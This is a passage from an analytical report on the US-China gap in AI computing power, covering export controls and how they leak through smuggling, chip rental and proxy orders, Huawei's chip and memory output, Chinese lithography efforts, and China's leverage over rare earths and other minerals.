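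Secrecy adds to the uncertainty. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, treat their figures for China as lower bounds because they count only verified systems. They left China out of a chart of planned clusters for lack of information. Smuggled chips are another large unknown. Epoch AI estimates that they amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. Military and intelligence agencies in both countries presumably also have compute that no public count includes. Hidden sites could change China's share by several percentage points, but to match the United States, China would have to be hiding more than 10 million H100-equivalents, which is hard to believe when the whole world had bought only about 20 million.

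### Electricity

China has an advantage in electricity for new data centres, which chip counts leave out. According to the two governments' figures, China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added about 50. Much of China's new capacity is wind and solar, which on average produce well below their maximum output, but China still builds far faster than the United States.

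In the United States, a developer may wait years for a connection to the grid, and local opposition or slow permits can delay new power lines. Some companies install their own gas turbines instead. Demand is growing quickly. OpenAI alone expects to go from 1.9 gigawatts to a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Chips became scarcer than electricity in 2026, but if chip production catches up with demand, power could again limit how fast American companies expand.

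China, by contrast, is short of chips rather than power. Running 10 million H100-equivalents at Horinger's efficiency would take about 21 gigawatts before cooling, a small fraction of what China adds to its grid in a year, but China does not have enough chips to use that much. Because power is cheap and plentiful, Chinese companies can tolerate inefficient hardware, so China's share of world AI compute looks larger when measured in gigawatts. Europe 2031 puts it at 11.5 per cent by that measure, but only about 5 per cent in H100-equivalents.

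## How US export controls work and where they leak

China is short of AI chips partly because the United States restricts what Chinese companies can buy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and issues the licences. A sale may need a licence because of the chip's performance, who is buying it, what it will be used for, or what technology was used to make it.

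### How the rules work

BIS measures a chip's performance with a figure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × length in bits of the numbers used

An H100 can carry out 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence to go to China. So do some slower chips that fit a lot of performance into a small area, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to replace one large one.

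A licence requirement can be close to a ban or close to a formality, depending on how officials review applications. BIS refuses nearly all applications under a "presumption of denial", but weighs each one under "case-by-case review". The government can therefore open or close a market without changing the thresholds.

Other rules, such as the Entity List, apply to specific buyers. Companies on the list, which has included Huawei since 2019, need a licence even for American products that others can buy freely. A listed company can avoid this by buying through a subsidiary with another name, so in September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies. Under a trade truce with China, BIS suspended this rule until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025).

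Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan needs a US licence to go to China if it exceeds the performance limits, even if it never passes through the United States. A company that ignores the rule risks heavy fines and losing access to American equipment.

Controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to stop China from making the chips it cannot buy. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to supply Chinese plants that make processors at about 16 nanometres or finer, and US citizens have needed one to help those plants. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls in 2023. The Dutch rules cover ASML's better deep-ultraviolet machines, which are older technology than EUV but can make fairly advanced chips if the plant exposes each wafer several times. In December 2024 the United States claimed authority over more foreign-made tools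 but offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands if they adopted controls in line with its own, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. The same update added 140 companies to the Entity List, including some in Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

### From 2022 to 2025

The controls of October 2022 stopped American designers from selling their best AI chips to China, a change that CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) called a landmark in relations between the two countries. But the first thresholds applied only to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the originals. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that the Bureau of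 Industry and Security (BIS) put too much weight on these links and underestimated how far a developer could get by using large numbers of weaker chips.

BIS closed this gap a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the test for link speed. Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold that would have applied to it. The Trump administration required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, but agreed that summer to let Nvidia sell it in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying it.

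In January 2025, the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country and capped how many most countries could buy. Companies and allied governments objected, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

| Chip | TPP | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | Licence required since 2022 |
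| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | No licence required until April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

### Selling the H200

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The rule that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January and introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits admit the H200 and AMD's closest equivalent, the MI325X, but exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20.

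An exporter has to meet a long list of conditions. It must show that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. China can receive at most half as many units of a product as have been shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to go there first. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips over the internet, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China and six other countries.

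The January rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting a licence to install H200s in Shanghai than in Singapore.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s to China in one quarter, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each, and then halted shipments. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same rated speed, so these sales added roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents, about as much compute as Huawei's entire site at Horinger. That is only about 4 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute inside China, but several years of sales at that pace would have made a large difference.

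The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the policy helps China develop better frontier models and that its conditions are hard to enforce. The technical conditions are easier to check because a laboratory can measure a chip before it leaves the United States. Once the chip is in a Chinese data centre, American officials rely largely on the owner to tell them who is using it.

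### Smuggling

A smuggler usually needs a third-country company with no visible Chinese owner. The company buys servers, declares it will use them itself, and resells them. In December 2025, the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, in part by relabelling them with the name of a fake company.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the median is right, about a third of the compute in China arrived illegally. Nanos and colleagues estimate that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, which suggests a higher number. At OpenAI's average of about 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent, that would be nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents, although some of those chips may have arrived in 2026.

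Trade records also hint at leaks in the controls. China's customs data show 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan's data show going to China. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. A server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China counts as Taiwanese in China's figures and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence.

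The prices of servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia are harder to explain without smuggling. Nanos and colleagues calculate that these servers cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server and about as much as one full of advanced AI chips. They put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If all of it consisted of $400,000 servers with eight chips each, China would have received about 220,000 chips. They also believe that even more chips reach China through the United States, but their evidence for that is not public. Trade statistics alone can't show which chips the servers contained, so they support the case that smuggling is large but can't establish the number of chips.

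### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip can rent time on one abroad, and until November 2026 this was generally legal. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network does not count as an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies began using this gap soon after the first controls. iFlyTek, a speech-recognition company already on the Entity List, rented access to Nvidia's A100 through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad became China's largest single source of compute.

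Megaspeed International built data centres across Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips and sold the computing time to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. If they did, Megaspeed was involved in both legal rental and illegal diversion, which are hard for outsiders to tell apart because both begin with the same purchase. US policymakers are also scrutinising a former Megaspeed executive for possible ties to the Chinese government.

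US officials tightened the rules on buying advanced chips before they dealt with renting them. A 2023 rule already required a licence to sell the chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, which had rewritten some of the same provisions, exporters could argue that this requirement had lapsed too. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS rejected that reading in guidance of 31 May 2026. Exporters therefore needed a licence to sell the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, but the subsidiary could still rent them from somebody else. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August BIS was studying how Chinese developers rented chips, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew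 attention to the practice.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, but it has not become law. The bill would give BIS explicit authority over foreigners' use of controlled chips through the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). An earlier version stalled in the Senate, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that industry groups and foreign governments were wary of giving the US government such broad power over an international service.

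### The November rule

BIS used its existing powers instead. Its interim final rule was published and took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments due by 19 January 2027. The main provision requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the parties know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis of the text by the law firm Morrison Foerster, shows that the provision applies to data centres worldwide and depends on who the customers are, although Johnson describes it as covering data centres in the embargoed countries.

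Twelve million TPP is the capacity of about 760 H100s, or about 330 B200s. Frontier AI clusters are far larger, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has more than 1,400 times as much capacity. The rule adds up the capacity of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster across several buildings. A Chinese developer could still rent small amounts from many unconnected operators, but it would need more than 130 of them to reach 100,000 H100-equivalents. That might work for inference, which splits easily into separate jobs, but hardly for training a large model.

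Data centres that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements open to challenge. There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the posts or products people see online. This exception could become a new leak, because the same chips can train language models and BIS would struggle to check what a customer runs on them.

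A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Local data-centre companies can still get chips, but they now face a delay that their American competitors avoid. The rule also restores older licence requirements for several dozen other countries, including the Gulf states, and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia, expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing at data centres across Southeast Asia (Park Ji-eun, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준*). Malaysia is considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips.

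Suppliers have reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver servers already on order. Some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused related loans. Fear of breaking the rule may therefore limit supply more than BIS's inspectors could.

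Data centres in the United States remain a gap. The rule covers exports and transfers within other countries, so it does not apply to chips that stay in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap.

It is unclear how strictly officials will apply the rule, because the US government was divided over it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department, which still decides on the licences, had resisted.

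### Proxy orders and Taiwan's controls

A Chinese chip designer that cannot order from TSMC under its own name may do so through another company. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors and found silicon made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. The order appears to have come through Sophgo, a Chinese designer that denied any connection with Huawei. CSIS later estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million processor dies (the silicon pieces that hold the circuits) through intermediaries. Some of the compute counted as Chinese-made in national totals was therefore made in Taiwan.

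The United States responded in January 2025 by making chip plants responsible for checking whether the chips they make are restricted. A plant must now presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless the designer has US approval or the plant has other acceptable evidence, such as a trusted packaging company's confirmation that the chip has too few transistors to be restricted. The November rule narrows these alternatives for designers without approval, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. These checks should make another case like Sophgo's less likely, since a false statement from the customer is no longer enough to get a restricted chip made. They also create more paperwork for designers of ordinary chips.

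Taiwan has its own export controls. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to the list of organisations that Taiwanese companies cannot supply with strategic goods without a licence. The government now plans to make it a crime to send controlled chips or servers to a forbidden user through a false buyer. Taiwanese prosecutors can seize records and question witnesses on the island, which American officials cannot do without Taiwan's help. But a Malaysian dealer who resells a server months after it left Taiwan would be much harder to reach.

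### Whether the controls work

Chinese developers' behaviour suggests that the controls hold them back. They have rented large numbers of chips abroad, bought others from smugglers and ordered 1.5 million H20s when that was the best chip they could legally buy. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

A rough calculation suggests how much the controls have reduced China's compute. In November 2023, Nvidia told investors that China and a few smaller markets covered by the new rules had been providing 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If China had bought that share of all the AI compute sold through 2025, it would have had 4 to 5 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's estimate is 1.8 million inside the country, or 2.8 million including rented chips. The United States would probably still have had about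 three times as much compute as China, instead of about seven times. This calculation may exaggerate the effect of the controls, because American companies have since come to spend far more on data centres than their Chinese competitors, and China's share of the market would probably have fallen anyway. The controls seem to explain a substantial part of the gap, and higher American spending explains much of the rest.

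Opponents focus more on what the United States loses. While lobbying Trump to loosen the controls, Huang argued that American companies competing abroad would help hold back their Chinese rivals. Sales to China pay for research on the next chip, and Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips keep writing software for them. If they have to use Huawei's chips instead, they will help fix the faults in Huawei's software, and Huawei can then sell a better product to the rest of the world.

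The lost revenue mattered little during the chip shortage of 2026. The $2.4 billion of H200 sales was less than 5 per cent of Nvidia's revenue for a quarter. The loss would matter more if demand elsewhere fell. The argument about software is more serious, because Huawei gains customers who would otherwise have preferred Nvidia. But Beijing began discouraging purchases of the H20 just as Washington allowed them again, so unrestricted sales might not have kept China dependent on American chips for long.

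*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 paper by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and colleagues, found that American suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock-market value when the government restricted sales to their Chinese customers. They also lost revenue and cut jobs, and did not replace those customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries. The study covers many kinds of technology, mostly from before the AI boom, so its findings apply more to suppliers of ordinary components than to Nvidia, whose market value has since grown by trillions of dollars.

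Beijing calls the controls an abuse of national security that disrupts everyone's supply chains, and it filed a complaint with the World Trade Organization in December 2022. Chinese officials also argue that the controls will fail because they push China to make its own chips. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, well beyond what the equipment controls were meant to allow. But the controls sped up an existing policy, since China had set up its first large state fund for chips in 2014.

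Neither side can cite a period when the controls worked as written. ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up more than half of China's compute. Strict enforcement could therefore have cut that supply by about half, but it would also have sent more Chinese customers to Huawei.

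## How far China can replace foreign chips, and the pressure it can apply in return

Huawei can take Nvidia's place in China only if it can get enough processors and memory, and Chinese plants do not yet make enough of either at the necessary quality. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and part of that output depends on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. But China dominates the supply of several minerals that foreign factories need, and in 2025 it used that dominance to bargain over American technology controls.

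### Fine circuits from older machines

SMIC, China's largest foundry, has no EUV machines. It prints its best chips with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a much longer wavelength. The wavelength limits how closely a machine can print parallel lines in one exposure:

smallest spacing = 0.5 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The best DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and have an aperture of 1.35, so their limit is about 71 nanometres. A standard EUV machine uses 13.5-nanometre light and has an aperture of 0.33, so its limit is about 20 nanometres. The densest lines on a 7-nanometre-class chip repeat roughly every 40 nanometres, much too close together for DUV to print in one exposure.

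SMIC therefore builds each fine pattern in several steps. In one common method, the plant prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film, and etches away the original lines. The remaining film forms two lines for every one the machine printed. Repeating the process gives four. Each additional step takes time and money, and must line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres.

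SMIC's chips are good but well behind TSMC's. Its best process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3. The processor's circuits were denser than before, but it was still much less energy-efficient than foreign competitors. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at the 5–7-nanometre class until at least 2030.

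AI processors are harder to make than phone processors because they are larger. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies without any is:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone processor with an assumed 70 per cent yield, which implies about one defect per 380 mm². At that rate, only 12 per cent of 800 mm² dies would work. SMIC's real defect rate is secret, but at any defect rate this high, yield falls steeply as die area increases.

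Huawei has responded by using smaller dies. Its Ascend 910C, the main chip of 2025, joins two dies of about 665 mm² each, many of which TSMC reportedly made. The Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, joins two dies of about 400 mm² each. At the defect rate in the example, the yield would rise from 18 to 35 per cent. But the 950 has less silicon than the 910C and does fewer calculations per second.

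### The memory shortage

Good processors are of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China's best hope of making it is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), its largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. To turn DRAM into HBM, a company thins the memory dies, runs thousands of tiny connections through them and stacks them. Each added layer makes the stack more likely to fail. If each of eight layers has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, only 43 per cent of stacks will work.

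In August 2026, CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. By late October, the company reportedly planned to start regular production even though only 20 to 30 per cent of its output worked (Hess, 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*). A month later, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping memory under its own brand without naming the supplier.

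Foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has filled the gap. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks by the time the American restrictions took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Beijing's requests in trade talks also suggest that memory is the tightest limit. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

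### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production from the number of chips each source of memory could support. The last column below converts the chips into H100-equivalents, counting an Ascend 950 as about 0.5 H100s and a 910C as about 0.8.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
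| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Nvidia is expected to make 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents. That is about four times as many chips as Huawei, each with six or seven times the computing power, so Nvidia's total computing power is about 26 times as large. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's share would be only 6 per cent. The estimate for smuggled memory is the weakest part, because it rests on unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors that allegedly sent HBM to China. But the estimate of Huawei's total chip output matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company expected to ship 1.5 million chips.

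Chips with Chinese memory account for only about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 per cent of Nvidia's output, and most of those are 950PRs, which have no HBM. The 950PR is meant for the first stage of inference, when a model processes the user's prompt. The chip can process many words of the prompt at once, so it does a lot of arithmetic with each piece of data it fetches. To generate the answer, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters again for every new word, so slow memory limits its speed.

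Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips, while Huawei already sells one with 384 and plans one with 8,192. In Nvidia's system, any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei cannot provide that across thousands of chips, so distant ones share links that may become congested. Good software could keep most traffic between neighbouring chips, but Huawei has not published measurements showing how well this works. Larger systems may narrow the gap with Nvidia, but they do not reduce the number of chips Huawei has to make.

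### Projections to 2030

Chinese memory production is growing fast, but Nvidia's output is growing too. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028.

| Scenario | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM added | About 11 million | About 11% |
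| 2030, very rapid growth in Chinese memory | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The smuggling scenario would require more than $40 billion of smuggled memory in one year, which Epoch AI calls implausible. The 2030 scenario assumes that China's memory plants can start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30 per cent of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Even then, Huawei would make only a fraction of what Nvidia is likely to have made two years earlier.

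Huawei trails Nvidia in 2026 mainly because it has less memory, but in Epoch AI's projections for 2028, its weaker processors matter almost as much. If we count only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so its output is almost 200 times as large. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, which would still leave a gap of about 100 times. Huawei would need better processors as well as more memory to catch up.

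The gap is smaller when measured by how fast the chips can move data. By that measure, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028. Huawei's 950DT may match Nvidia's B300 in data moved per dollar if it sells for the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes. For a Chinese company that mainly wants to run existing models, Huawei's chips are a better substitute than their arithmetic speed suggests.

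### Stacking processors

Huawei plans to improve its processors over the long term by stacking two or more layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. By 2031 it aims to use two 5-nanometre-class layers to fit as many transistors over a given area as a 1.4-nanometre process would. Stacking also shortens some connections inside the chip, which saves time and energy. Huawei reports that its first stacked phone processor, in 2026, has 54 per cent more transistors per unit of area and uses 41 per cent less power.

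China has decades of experience in chip packaging, and the United States does not control most of the machines that bond the layers. Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market in one type of bonding machine, earned 45 per cent of its revenue in China at the end of 2025, up from 27 per cent in the first half of that year.

Large AI chips will be much harder to stack than phone chips. A phone processor uses about 10 watts and an AI chip uses hundreds, so heat builds up between the layers. Stacking also lowers yield if a plant bonds whole wafers together without choosing the good dies first, because a stack works only when both dies do. About half the stacks would work at the phone chip's assumed yield of 70 per cent, but fewer than 2 per cent at the 12 per cent yield of an 800 mm² die. Testing the dies before bonding avoids much of that waste but makes the process slower.

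Huawei does not plan to stack its Ascend chips until 2030, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack far denser layers in 2028. Stacking also puts more transistors in each chip without increasing the number of transistors made from each wafer, so it would help Huawei build better chips but do little to ease China's shortage of wafers.

### Why some forecasts are more optimistic

SMIC may be able to make far more AI processors. Patel and colleagues forecast that its capacity for 7-nanometre and finer chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had unlimited HBM, equivalent to about 4 million H100s, or 17 per cent of Nvidia's output. They expected it to make only about 300,000 without more foreign HBM.

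Huawei did better than the low forecast because it designed a chip that needs no HBM. Patel and colleagues had mentioned this option but thought slower memory was unsuitable for the most demanding AI work. They were probably right about the chip's limits, but Huawei could still sell it for less demanding work. Forecasts based on a fixed supply limit can be too low when companies find ways to design around the shortage.

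Other analysts think SMIC's capacity is the tighter limit. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call it a more immediate constraint than chip design. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC's plants ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter, a figure that includes its older processes. But a rough calculation suggests that memory is the main limit for Huawei. At a 35 per cent yield, a wafer provides about 50 good dies for the Ascend 950, so the 1.07 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate would need fewer than 5,000 wafers a month, even if a fifth of the chips failed in packaging. That is less than a tenth of the capacity SemiAnalysis forecast. Wafers could be the main limit only if SMIC's yields or real capacity are much lower than these figures, or if phone makers and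 other chip designers take most of the supply.

In September 2026, Huawei moved the launch of its Ascend 960DT chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027, and promised a new chip every year through 2029, according to Ma (2026), *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Epoch AI already treats the 960 as Huawei's main chip in 2028, so an earlier launch would mostly help in 2027, and only if there is enough memory for it.

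One optimistic forecast, reported in *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026), is that China will be 66 per cent self-sufficient in advanced chips by 2035. Self-sufficiency is the share of China's own demand that its plants can meet, so China could reach that level and still have much less compute than the United States. Observers quoted in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) consider the move to Chinese chips irreversible, whatever Washington does. This is plausible, since SMIC now earns 91 per cent of its revenue in China, but customers who switch permanently to Huawei may still get less compute than Nvidia would have sold them.

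The pessimists also assume that Nvidia keeps growing. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations by the former State Department official McGuire, assumes that Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei's output, measured in computing power, still falls from 4 to 2 per cent of Nvidia's, because the analysis assumes that Nvidia makes 50 per cent more chips each year and that each generation is much faster. If spending on AI collapsed outside China, Huawei's output would rise relative to Nvidia's even if Huawei made no more chips than planned.

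### China's attempt to build EUV machines

An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine would let SMIC print finer circuits in fewer steps. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) revealed that China has a prototype. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built it in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, using parts from old ASML machines and restricted components from Japan. It had been producing EUV light since early 2025 but had not made working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. The mirrors were the main weakness, because the team could not obtain optics as good as those Zeiss makes for ASML.

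The prototype had still made no chips by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). In October, a Shanghai company, Langdao Silex, demonstrated a separate EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts. The company said 90 per cent of the components were Chinese and that it needed three to five years to bring the source to market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML has run a source at 1,000 watts under the conditions its customers require, according to Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026). Each part of the wafer needs a certain dose of light, so a machine with a weak source prints very slowly.

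South Korean specialists interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, a professor at Hanyang University, thinks Beijing may publicise prototypes to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless. He notes that China announced a DUV machine several years ago, but he has not yet heard of a plant using it in mass production.

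*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that China had begun making its own immersion machines, the most advanced type of DUV, for limited commercial use. The target is five a year, while ASML makes about 130. China should need less time than the roughly two decades ASML took, because it employs people who have built the machines. A few test chips around 2030 seem plausible, but mass production before the mid-2030s would be a surprise.

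### Minerals as leverage

China mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and refines about nine-tenths of them. It also makes about nine-tenths of the strong magnets that contain them, which are used in car motors, missiles, hard drives and factory machinery. China produces almost all of the world's primary gallium, which is used in radar and power electronics. It is also the largest producer of germanium, used in infrared lenses and optical fibre, and of antimony, used in ammunition and flame retardants.

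Beijing controls these exports through licences. An exporter must tell the Ministry of Commerce who will use the material and for what purpose, and officials can approve, delay or refuse the application. They can therefore cut supply without announcing a ban, much as American officials can by changing how they review applications to export chips. The Chinese government also learns from the applications which foreign factories depend on which materials, an example of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

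In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted HBM, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, and magnets made with them, to any country. Approvals were slow, and by May China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford stopped production at a Chicago car plant for a week, and Suzuki stopped making one of its models in Japan.

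China's pressure worked, at least in part. The United States restricted sales of chip design software to China in late May, then lifted the restrictions in July after China agreed to speed up rare-earth exports. According to Patel and colleagues, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick also described the renewed sales of Nvidia chips that summer as part of the deal to restart rare-earth shipments.

In October 2025 China announced rules modelled partly on America's foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese licences to export some products with as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese rare earths by value, and officials would have reviewed sales for advanced chipmaking case by case. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. After he met Xi in South Korea at the end of the month, China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended its restrictions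 on companies half-owned by firms on the Entity List.

China extended its side of the truce twice in November 2026, by two months each time. One extension kept its new rare-earth controls suspended (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026), and the other did the same for some controls on other minerals (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026).

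| Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Ban on exports to US military users | In force |
| Wider rare-earth rules (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |

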